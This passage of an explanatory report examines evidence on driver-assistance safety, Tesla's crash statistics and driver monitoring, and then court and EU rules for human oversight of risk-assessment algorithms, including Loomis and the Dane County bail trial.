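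The largest study is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), a data-sharing group of NHTSA and eleven carmakers that does not include Tesla. The study linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states.

The analysts did not know how far each car had been driven, so they used a method called quasi-induced exposure. It compares crashes that a feature is meant to prevent with "control" crashes that it should not affect. The number of control crashes stands in for how much the cars were on the road. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

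effectiveness = 1 − (relevant crashes ÷ control crashes, with the feature) / (relevant crashes ÷ control crashes, without it)

If cars with emergency braking hit the vehicle ahead 50 times for every 100 control crashes, and cars without it do so 100 times, the estimated effectiveness is 50 per cent. PARTS also accounted for differences between the drivers, vehicles and conditions.

| Feature | Reduction in all relevant crashes | Reduction in those with moderate or worse injuries |
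|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | 49.1% | 55.3% |
| Lane departure warning with lane keeping | 5.3% | 9.2% |
| The same, plus lane centring | 4.4% | 10.6% |

The relevant crashes are those in which the car hit the vehicle ahead, for emergency braking, and those in which a single vehicle left the road, for the lane features. Lane keeping, unlike lane centring, steers only when the car starts to drift. Adding lane centring had no clear effect, as the estimate got slightly worse for all crashes but slightly better for the more serious ones. Emergency braking improved with newer generations, from 44 to 53 per cent.

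Like the IIHS studies, this one counts a feature as present if the factory installed it, even if the driver had switched it off. That matters more for lane centring than for emergency braking, because drivers have to turn lane centring on each time they use it. The small lane-centring estimates therefore reflect the effect of buying a car with the feature rather than the effect of supervising it in use.

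*Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (PARTS, 2026) used the same data to look for conditions in which equipped cars made up an unusually large share of the relevant crashes. Cars with emergency braking were overrepresented in front-to-rear crashes on curves, on wintry roads and among older drivers. Cars with all the lane features were overrepresented in road departures among drivers aged 65 and over, and on roads with three lanes or with five or more. These results suggest where the features may help less, but the study did not measure effectiveness and can't show what caused the pattern. The finding about wintry roads fits NHTSA's Autopilot cases, in which many cars left the road after losing traction.

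### Tesla's crash figures

Tesla draws a far more favourable conclusion from its own data. Its safety report for the third quarter of 2024 gave one crash per 7.08 million miles driven with Autopilot, one per 1.29 million miles in Teslas driven without it, and a US average of about one per 670,000 miles. At face value, a Tesla on Autopilot with a supervising driver is more than five times as safe as a Tesla driven without it, and about ten times as safe as the average car.

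The comparison between Teslas is the more useful of the two because the cars are similar, but the roads differ. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have no oncoming traffic and few junctions, pedestrians or cyclists. Suppose, purely for illustration, that drivers crash 0.2 times per million miles on motorways and once per million miles elsewhere, and that Autopilot makes no difference on either. If 90 per cent of Autopilot miles and 20 per cent of other miles are on motorways, the overall rates per million miles are:

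with Autopilot: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28

without Autopilot: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.84

Autopilot would appear three times as safe as manual driving even if it had no effect on safety. Drivers can widen the gap by switching it off in heavy rain or confusing roadworks, because the most dangerous miles then count as manual driving.

Comparisons of Teslas with the national average also reflect differences in drivers and vehicles. The average includes teenagers, who crash more than middle-aged people and are less likely to own a Tesla. It also includes many old cars without automatic emergency braking, which PARTS estimates would roughly halve the rate at which they hit the vehicle ahead. Teslas may therefore crash less than the average car partly for reasons unrelated to Autopilot or how well drivers supervise it.

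Tesla's published crash rates also typically count a crash only if it sets off an airbag or another explosive safety device, such as a seat-belt tensioner, NHTSA found. Airbags go off in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police. A company that counted only its airbag crashes and compared them with all police-reported crashes elsewhere would seem more than five times as safe, even if its cars crashed just as often. The distortion in Tesla's figures is probably smaller, because seat-belt tensioners can fire without an airbag. It also largely cancels out when Tesla compares its own cars with and without Autopilot, because it uses the same threshold for both.

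Tesla attributes a crash to Autopilot if the system switched off within five seconds before impact, so a last-moment handover does not remove the crash from the count. But researchers can't use these figures to separate the effect of Autopilot from the effect of easier roads, let alone to measure how many crashes the supervising driver prevents. For that, they would also need to know how often the car would have crashed if nobody had intervened.

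Better data would settle some of this. In 2017, NTSB recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report crashes and miles driven with these systems on. By 2020, NTSB had classified NHTSA's response as unacceptable. Its 2026 report on BlueCruise found that federal rules still did not require cars to record what their partial automation was doing in a crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum.

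## Can vehicle design keep drivers attentive?

The Tesla drivers whose crashes NHTSA studied had met the car's attention requirements, yet most braked too late or not at all. Carmakers can try to measure attention better and respond sooner when it lapses. They can also design the car so that the driver keeps helping to steer. Tesla's cars are the best-documented case because Tesla changed its attention checks in a recall and NHTSA then examined the result.

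### What a car can detect

The cheapest method uses a sensor in the power steering that measures torque, or twisting force. A hand on the wheel usually adds a small, uneven force, so the car treats the wheel as unheld if that force disappears for long enough. The sensor may miss a driver who is holding the wheel lightly on a straight road, and a knee or a weight hung from the rim may register as a hand. Some carmakers instead put a touch sensor in the rim, which can detect a still hand. Neither sensor measures where the driver is looking.

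Cameras come closer to measuring attention. A small camera in front of the driver films the face, usually in infrared light so that it works at night. Software works out which way the head is turned from features such as the nose and the corners of the eyes. If the pupils are visible, it also estimates the direction of gaze. It starts a timer when the driver's gaze leaves the road. Dark glasses can hide the pupils, so the software may miss a driver who keeps their head up and lowers their eyes to a phone.

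How the system times glances away from the road matters as much as the camera. In the San Antonio crash, even a brief glance at the road reset Ford's five-second timer. Under that rule, a driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.9 seconds and glanced up for 0.2 would watch the road about 4 per cent of the time without getting an alert. The warning system in the Munich simulator closed this loophole by also counting the total time the driver looked away.

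No production sensor can directly detect when a driver looking at the road is thinking about something else. People absorbed in thought or conversation tend to stare straight ahead and check their mirrors less, so a camera that times glances away from the road may classify them as unusually attentive. Software could look for missing mirror checks instead, but this could raise many false alarms because an attentive driver on an empty motorway also has little reason to check the mirrors.

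### Alerts, slowing and lockouts

When the timer runs out, most systems start with a message or icon and then add sound or vibration. If the driver still doesn't respond, many slow the car, sometimes to a stop, and some can't be switched on again for the rest of the trip.

These steps deal with different problems. A sound can reach a driver who is looking at a phone and would miss an icon. Slowing the car helps if the driver is asleep or ill and can't respond, although a car that stops in a motorway lane is a hazard. A lockout penalises drivers who could respond but don't. It works only if they value the system, and it encourages them to satisfy the sensor, which they can learn to do without supervising the car.

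### Shared steering

In some cars, lane centring switches off when the driver nudges the wheel to move away from a lorry. In others, it stays on and lets the driver adjust the car's position within the lane. Engineers call the second design shared or cooperative steering.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist allow shared steering, while General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stop centring the car when the driver steers. The owners watched videos showing the driver's view from a car of their own brand. One video showed a clear road. In another, the car passed a pickup towing a trailer whose wheels touched the lane line, and in a third, the pickup and trailer had been weaving in and out of their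 lane.

The two groups gave similar answers about holding the wheel on the clear road. Owners of cars with shared steering were 40 per cent less likely than the others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel when passing the steady trailer, and 48 per cent less likely with the weaving trailer. They were also 26 to 29 per cent more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane.

The survey measured what people said they would do, and different kinds of people may buy each brand. But hands-free driving alone is unlikely to explain the result, because each group included one system that allows it and one that doesn't. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers may avoid steering because switching the system back on is a nuisance. Yet most owners thought their system stayed on when they steered, whether or not it did. If Mueller is right, drivers must be changing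 their habits because of this nuisance without understanding what causes it.

In the virtual-reality experiment in Delft, participants reacted sooner when they and the automation steered together, which is tentative evidence of actual behaviour. Shared steering might also prevent some of the crashes that happen after drivers accidentally switch off Autosteer.

### How Autopilot compared with its competitors

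During its investigation, NHTSA requested data from other makers of Level 2 systems and tested some of their cars. It called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining a weak check on drivers' attention with a permissive system. Autopilot resisted drivers' attempts to steer and switched off Autosteer if they persisted. The other systems NHTSA tested paused lane centring while the driver steered, then resumed it automatically. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

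A weak check on driver attention is less dangerous in a car that needs frequent correction, because the driver has to stay involved anyway. NHTSA compared Tesla with other makers mainly by judging their designs. It decided against simply comparing crash counts because Tesla receives automatic reports of some crashes, while most of the other makers it questioned rely on customers to report them.

### Recall 23V838

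In December 2023, Tesla filed recall 23V838, covering 2,031,220 cars. The company accepted in its recall report that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances. It did not agree with NHTSA's analysis, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla issues OTA recall to improve Autopilot safeguards*. The remedy was a wireless software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the update's five parts.

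| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers may not notice that they have switched off Autosteer | An optional setting makes steering cancel the cruise control as well, so the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers can use Autopilot away from motorways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and other traffic controls |
| Drivers may stop attending as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after it starts |
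| Drivers may stop attending later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
| Alerts are small and low on the screen | Larger text, placed higher, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

On 25 April 2024, the day it closed the original investigation, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ24009) to examine whether the remedy worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists new crashes and preliminary tests among the reasons. NHTSA had found 20 crashes in cars that had the update. In nine, the front of the car hit something in its path; in six, the car lost traction; and in five, the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident.

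The 20 crashes show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but they can't show whether it helped. NHTSA had earlier counted 216 crashes of the same three kinds in roughly a year to August 2023, or about 18 a month. The 20 crashes occurred in a little over four months, or about five a month. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the later count was preliminary, NHTSA may have received some reports late, and the cars did not all receive the update at once. A fair comparison would need the number of miles driven on Autopilot with and without the update.

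NHTSA's tests raise clearer doubts about the update. When its engineers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between updated and older software in when the warnings began. A driver who covers the camera may therefore lose one of the update's main benefits. The setting intended to prevent accidental overrides was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it even while driving. Drivers who don't know about the problem are unlikely to look for the setting. Tesla had also released separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes, and NHTSA wanted to know why the recall left them out.

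By January 2026, 2,007,492 cars, nearly 99 per cent of those recalled, had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy, and for counts of warnings and suspensions, which could have shown how drivers responded. Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire first response, so there is no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion to the query.

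### What Full Self-Driving now permits

The recall query excludes Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Some owners use it for 95 per cent of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). Tesla has not required American drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at any speed since it switched to monitoring them with the cabin camera in 2024, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*. The camera is therefore the main check on their attention.

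Tesla has since relaxed that check. In November 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders that the company would effectively allow drivers to text within a month or two. A month later, when an owner asked about texting with version 14.2.1, Musk replied that it depended on the traffic. Musk has said that version 14.3.3, released in May 2026, gives far fewer attention reminders, according to Rambler's *Tesla ослабила слежку за водителем*. Texting at the wheel is still illegal in 49 states. UA.News reports that NHTSA, as part of an inquiry into crashes in poor visibility, has asked Tesla to explain Musk's post about texting.

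Fewer reminders could be an improvement if Tesla has removed only unnecessary ones, like those Autopilot used to give drivers who already had a hand on the wheel. Permitting texting is harder to defend, because a driver who is reading or typing isn't watching the road, and traffic can change before the driver finishes the message.

Musk also promotes the system as safer travel for older people. In *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, Osmonbekov (2026) notes that Tesla's fine print requires the 93-year-old in its advertisement to watch the road, and that the people who most need such a system may be the least able to supervise it.

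European drivers face stricter checks. The Netherlands became the first European country to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving system in April 2026, according to Cars.ru's *Технология Tesla «Полное самоуправление» получила одобрение в Европе, но не в Великобритании*. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla later renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after German objections.

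In November 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved a Tesla update that warns drivers earlier and treats distraction during a manoeuvre as a full violation. It also requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h, where such speeds are legal. Ten other countries have recognised the Dutch approval, and a committee of EU member states has yet to vote on approval across the bloc. UA.News reports that RDW tested the update on its own track and on public roads and found no negative or unforeseen consequences. Those tests are reassuring about the software, but they don't show how attentive owners will be after several months. The update does suggest that Tesla could monitor its American customers more strictly if it chose to.

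### Do attentive drivers intervene?

Reminders can change where drivers look without making them respond to danger. In a test-track study by Victor and colleagues (2018), cited by Mueller, 76 people supervised a highly reliable car until it met an obstacle it would not avoid, either another car or a bag in the road. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of the 76 crashed while looking at the obstacle, even though the researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their own responsibility.

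These drivers evidently expected the car to handle what they could see. People may feel safer on a test track than on a public road, and may assume that researchers won't let them crash, so 28 per cent is a poor estimate of how often this would happen in traffic. But the Munich simulator study found a similar gap between looking and responding. Gaze monitoring can deal with a driver who isn't looking, but a driver who trusts the car too much needs to understand better what it can do, and may have to experience its limits to learn this.

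There is less evidence about crashes. IIHS's comparisons of Nissans and BMWs didn't test different monitoring systems. NTSB investigated the two BlueCruise crashes and found that Ford's monitoring "did not effectively mitigate visual distraction and driver disengagement", as Collision Repair Mag reported. But NTSB studied only crashes that happened, so its findings can't show how many others the monitoring prevented. To measure that, researchers would need to compare crash rates per mile in similar cars with stricter and looser monitoring.

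### Annoyance and evasion

Stricter alerts may also backfire if drivers find them irritating and turn them off. Mueller describes observations of more than 2,000 vehicles brought to six carmakers' dealerships in 2023. Automatic emergency braking was on in 93 per cent of the cars that had it. Among cars that could only warn of a lane departure, the warning was on in 57 per cent. An earlier study found that drivers were more likely to leave lane systems on if they vibrated instead of beeping, so quieter alerts may do more good than louder ones.

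The objection is weaker for partial automation. Drivers usually cannot turn off its attention checks separately, so an annoyed driver has to stop using the system and steer. If partial automation has no proven safety benefit, the driver loses a convenience but, as far as is known, little protection, as long as emergency braking stays on. But Ford let drivers turn off emergency braking and still use BlueCruise, as Collision Repair Mag notes.

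Evasion is a more serious problem, because the driver keeps using the automation without supervising it. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes owners who posted videos of themselves sleeping, gaming and watching television while the car drove. These videos can't show how common the behaviour is. Carmakers can make some kinds of evasion harder, for instance by preventing the system from running when something covers the camera. But stricter checks may also give more drivers a reason to evade them.

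Carmakers also have a commercial reason to avoid annoying their customers. Musk presented the reduction in reminders as making the car more comfortable to drive. A company that monitors drivers strictly may lose buyers to one that doesn't, which is an argument for minimum standards that apply to every carmaker.

### Ratings and minimum standards

IIHS published its first ratings of partial automation safeguards in March 2024. Of 14 systems, it rated Lexus's Teammate acceptable, two others marginal and 11 poor. The systems rated poor included Pilot Assist, BlueCruise, Autopilot and the test version of Full Self-Driving. To earn a good rating, a system has to monitor the driver's gaze and hands, escalate its alerts quickly and allow shared steering. It also must not work if the driver has unfastened the seat belt or disabled emergency braking. The ratings measure whether a car has these safeguards,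 not whether its owners pay attention. Software updates can make the ratings out of date.

Governments can require such safeguards. UN Regulation 171, which a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted in 2024, covers Level 2 systems in countries that apply it, including those of the EU. It requires a system to monitor whether the driver is engaged, escalate its warnings, and bring the car to a controlled stop if the driver doesn't respond. China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory standard for Level 2 systems in September 2025 and planned to apply it from 2027. The draft would require cars to detect when drivers take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road.

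The United States has no comparable federal standard. After the BlueCruise investigation, NTSB called for stronger federal guidelines and performance standards, and for monitoring that detects distraction better. It also wanted Ford to reduce excessive speeding with BlueCruise, which let drivers set a speed up to 20 mph above the limit. A rule requiring only a camera would not have been enough in San Antonio, because the Ford already had one. A performance standard could specify how soon a car must respond to a driver who keeps looking away between brief glances at the road.

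## What must officials do when they use algorithms in criminal justice?

The rules for courts and police are much less exact than a performance standard for cars. Most let officials use an imperfect algorithm as long as a person makes the final decision, and leave that person to work out when the algorithm is wrong.

### State v. Loomis

The best-known American ruling on the subject is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other charges, but the plea agreement still allowed the judge to consider them at sentencing.

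The judge received a background report on Loomis with a COMPAS assessment attached. He was rated high risk on all three COMPAS scales, which cover pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender should go to prison, but the prosecutor cited the scores anyway. The judge mentioned the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under earlier supervision and the risk assessment when ruling out probation. The two sentences totaled six years in prison and five years of supervision.

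Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the use of COMPAS had violated his constitutional right to due process, or fair legal procedure, in three ways. He could not check the scores' accuracy, because Northpointe keeps its method of weighing the factors secret. The scores described groups, although he had a right to an individual sentence. They also took his gender into account. An expert witness for Loomis said the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

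The Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. On accuracy, it held that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with the scores, and could present other evidence that the scores were wrong. He could therefore correct a mistaken entry, but could not find out whether COMPAS gave too much weight to a correct one. On gender, the court reasoned that men reoffend more often on average, so including gender makes the scores more accurate. It also found no proof that the judge had relied on gender in sentencing him.

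The court relied on human judgement to keep sentencing individual. It acknowledged that someone who has never committed a violent offence can score medium or high for risk of violence because they are young and unemployed, were first arrested at an early age, and have a history of failed supervision. Wisconsin already encouraged corrections staff to override scores that did not fit the person, and the court expected judges to use their discretion in the same way. It said that basing a sentence mainly on the score might have violated due process, but that using the score alongside other factors did not.

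### What the court allowed

Under the ruling, a judge may use COMPAS to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and to set the conditions of that supervision. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score can't be the deciding factor in whether community supervision would be safe, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

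These instructions are hard to follow together, because diverting someone from prison is a decision about whether to imprison them. The requirement for independent reasons is also a weak check, since a judge influenced by the score can find such reasons afterwards. Loomis's judge said later that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. The judge may well have been right, as Loomis had 12 earlier arrests and his own lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. But nobody can test such a statement, and people don't always know what has influenced them.

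The court also required every background report containing a COMPAS assessment to list these limits and give five written warnings:

- The developer has refused to disclose how COMPAS weighs its factors or calculates its scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
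- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has finished checking it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
- Its developers designed COMPAS for corrections officials' decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The warnings give judges reasons to doubt COMPAS in general, but don't help them identify which scores to doubt. They also don't include an error rate, although the court's opinion cites a review of studies that put the tool's predictive validity between 0.50 and 0.73. If those figures are AUCs, the lowest is no better than chance. In Skitka's flight simulator, reminding students to verify the computer's instructions did not reduce their errors. Judges have more time and training than those students, but a standard paragraph in every report probably wouldn't change much.

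Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record each time they used it. She wrote that the justices repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and got few answers. The court had also refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief, even though, she wrote, "the court needed all the help it could get." A trial judge with a full day of sentencing hearings is unlikely to understand the tool better than the justices did.

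The Indiana Supreme Court had taken a similar approach six years earlier in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). The trial judge had mentioned the defendant's high score on the LSI-R, a questionnaire about matters such as criminal record, work, family and attitudes. The Supreme Court ruled that such scores may supplement a judge's own evaluation but may not determine the length of a sentence. It was more enthusiastic than the Wisconsin court, encouraging judges to use these tools, requiring no written warnings and leaving it to judges to give the scores "appropriate weight". Neither court cited evidence that judges can tell which scores are wrong.

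### Three kinds of oversight policy

Many governments also allow officials to use algorithms on the condition that people oversee them. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 laws, bills, court rulings, manuals and other documents from around the world, and sorted them by what they emphasise.

| Approach | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
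| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
| Insist that officials keep their discretion | 14 | The *Loomis* and *Malenchik* rulings |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's 2020 law on face recognition |

The counts are a better guide to the range of approaches than to how common each one is, because Green deliberately looked for documents about American criminal justice tools and a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania. Those documents make up ten of the 14 in the second group.

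A restriction on solely automated decisions does little for a defendant like Loomis, because a judge already makes the decision. Green points out that the restriction may even encourage an agency to add an employee who approves whatever the computer recommends. Twelve of the policies in this group give people a right to have a human review an automated decision. But people have to know about this right and use it, and by then the decision may already have harmed them.

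Policies that insist on discretion let officials disagree with the algorithm, but may not help them decide when to do so. The third group of policies tries to prevent rubber-stamping by requiring human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found no precise definition of that word in any of the seven documents, but they suggest three elements. The person must have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all other relevant information instead of depending on its output.

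A Wisconsin judge can reject a COMPAS score and must weigh other information, but can't fully understand the tool as long as its workings are secret. A judge using the PSA can formally meet all three conditions, because its scoring rules are public. Even when the conditions are met, Green doubts that people can reliably provide the protection these policies assume, and argues that the policies give governments false confidence in flawed tools.

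### European rules for police and courts

The European Union's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 governs how police and other criminal justice authorities handle personal data. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. National or EU law can authorise exceptions, but must provide safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. Article 11 has the same gap as the GDPR's similar rule, because a decision that an officer makes after reading a risk score is not solely automated unless the officer's part in it is a formality.

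The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further. It classes many police and court systems as "high-risk", including some that assess how likely a person is to reoffend. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that a person can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. In Skitka's experiment, learning about automation bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error.

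Article 14 is strictest about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This helps more if the two people make different mistakes. If each accepts 40 per cent of false matches, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 16 per cent. But a false match usually looks like the person in the picture, so both may well accept it. If the second person knows what the first decided, the second check may add very little. The Act also allows EU or national law to exempt police, border and asylum authorities from the two-person rule on the grounds that it is disproportionate, so the rule may not apply to some of the officials most likely to use such systems.

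Most of these duties are not yet in force. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems of this kind were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. This amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

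Systems already in use on the new date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A police force that adopts a risk assessment system in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies to it. The Law Enforcement Directive applies in the meantime.

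### What the rules leave open

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions from earlier research for overseeing an algorithm well: the overseer needs a means of intervening, enough information to evaluate the output, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role, such as wanting the decisions to be fair. The document is advice, not an interpretation of the law.

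Legal authority to overrule an algorithm does not by itself make an overseer free to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories that determined how much help they received. Staff had the power to change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. A judge is more independent than a job-centre clerk, but a junior police officer may not be.

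The EDPS also recommends giving overseers enough time for each case, but neither *Loomis* nor the two European laws set a minimum. The lack of a minimum matters most when decisions are quick, as in the old Illinois bond hearings. A judge who has only a few minutes to hear from both lawyers and set conditions can't also examine how each item in the defendant's record affected the score.

The AI Act requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary training, but does not specify its length or content. The 2026 amendment also weakened a more general duty to ensure that staff know enough about AI. Organisations now have to take measures to support the development of that knowledge. The EDPS wants training to include real examples of the system's failures, because research has found that seeing failures during training can reduce automation bias. The drivers in the Munich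 simulator likewise supervised better after they had experienced the system's limits.

Overseers also need to know how many errors to expect, or they can't tell whether they are intervening often enough. Suppose an algorithm gives the wrong recommendation in 25 of every 100 cases. An official who correctly overrides it in 10 cases still leaves 15 errors, but will think they have caught every error if they believe the algorithm is wrong only 10 per cent of the time. The AI Act requires developers to state a high-risk system's expected accuracy in its instructions, which is more than the Wisconsin warnings provide. But the Act sets no general maximum error rate, and the instructions go to the organisation, so the officer or judge may never see them.

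None of these rules requires experimental evidence that oversight works. While the AI Act was still a proposal, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine called for mandatory randomised trials of whether people can use a system's good advice and reject its bad advice. The final Act does not require such trials. Counting how often officials disagree with an algorithm is easier, but it is a poor substitute. An audit cited by the EDPS found that police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. The officers may have been deferring to the system, or its recommendations may usually have been sensible.

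A better test would use cases where the right answer is known. Airport X-ray software inserts pictures of weapons among the real bags at unpredictable times, then tells screeners whether they spotted each one. A police force could mix known false matches into its face recognition results during training and count how many its officers reject. Courts would find this harder because nobody knows in advance whether a defendant will reoffend, but they could at least test whether judges notice a conviction that belongs to somebody else.

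## Do judges correct the errors of risk scores?

A judge can improve on a risk score by disagreeing with it when it is wrong, even if the judge's own predictions are no more accurate overall. Researchers have tested in several American states whether judges do this, mostly at bail hearings, where the decision is close to a yes-or-no choice.

### The override test

Suppose a tool recommends either release or jail, and one of the two is right for each defendant. If the tool is wrong about someone, overriding it produces the right decision. If it is right, overriding it produces a mistake. Overrides therefore improve accuracy only if the judge is right in more than half of them:

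change in correct decisions = right overrides − wrong overrides

A judge's overrides increase the number of correct decisions only if more than half of them are right. Suppose a tool is right in 700 of 1,000 cases and a judge overrides it in 200. If the judge is right in 120 of those, the number of correct decisions rises to 740. If the judge is right in 90, it falls to 680. The threshold is the same for good and poor tools, but it is harder to reach with a good one. Someone who overrode this tool at random would be right only about 30 per cent of the time, so the judge has to find the cases in which the tool is unusually likely to be wrong.

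The test treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and many people would not. Let *p* be the probability that a defendant will fail if released, and suppose that wrongly releasing someone is *c* times as bad as wrongly jailing someone. Jailing the defendant avoids an expected harm of *cp* and causes one of 1 − *p*, so it is worthwhile only if:

*p* > 1 / (1 + *c*)

If wrongful detention and wrongful release are equally bad, the threshold for detaining a defendant is a 50 per cent risk. If wrongful release is four times as bad, the threshold is 20 per cent. Two judges who weigh these mistakes differently can therefore agree about a defendant's risk but disagree about whether to override the tool.

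### What nobody can observe

When a judge overrides a risk score to jail someone, nobody can check the decision, because nobody sees how that person would have behaved if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The simplest solution is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, but this rules out the possibility researchers want to test, that the judge correctly jailed some of them because of something the score missed.

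Assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released can determine the result. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared 62 bail judges with an algorithm. Under the best and worst possible assumptions, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent, so a more precise estimate required a better method.

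A second difficulty is that judges have aims besides prediction. A judge who gives a long sentence to a low-risk robber may accept the score and still think the crime deserves the sentence. Bail is easier to study because the law in many places largely limits judges to considering the risk of missed court dates and new crimes. Even then, records of new crimes depend on whether the police make an arrest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore have more confidence in studies of missed court dates, which courts record themselves.

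Researchers deal with the missing outcomes in two main ways. They can randomise which cases come with a score, or study courts that assign cases to strict and lenient judges more or less at random.

### The Dane County trial

The first randomised trial of a risk score in real bail hearings took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. Clerks calculated PSA scores for every case, but gave the judge a printout with the scores and a recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the first year and followed each defendant for 12 months. The percentages below come from the team's published counts.

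| | Without the printout (943 cases) | With the printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge released the defendant on a signed promise | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Defendant missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| Defendant committed a new crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| Defendant committed a new violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points when the judge saw the recommendation, an increase that chance would not easily explain. But the judge agreed with the tool about 70 per cent of the time even without seeing its recommendation, so a high rate of agreement is poor evidence that a judge is deferring to a tool. In both groups, 705 people were released on a signed promise. Showing the recommendation therefore hardly changed the number of people given cash bail, though it slightly changed which people received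 it.

To find out whether decisions became more accurate, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, counted two kinds of error. One is releasing someone on a signed promise who then fails. The other is demanding cash bail from someone who would not have failed on a signed promise. Nobody can count the second kind directly, but the total can be rewritten, with each term as a share of all defendants:

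error rate = (released on a promise and failed) − (released on a promise and did not fail) + (would not have failed on a promise)

The last term is unknown, but it should be about the same with and without the printout because the case numbers split defendants at random. Subtracting one error rate from the other therefore cancels it out. The court's records contain the two remaining terms.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy. In the published counts, the error rate with the printout was about 0.8 percentage points higher for missed court dates and about 1.7 points lower for new crimes. The margin of error for the first figure, calculated from the same counts, is about 7 points either way. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large improvement in accuracy, but it does not rule out a modest one.

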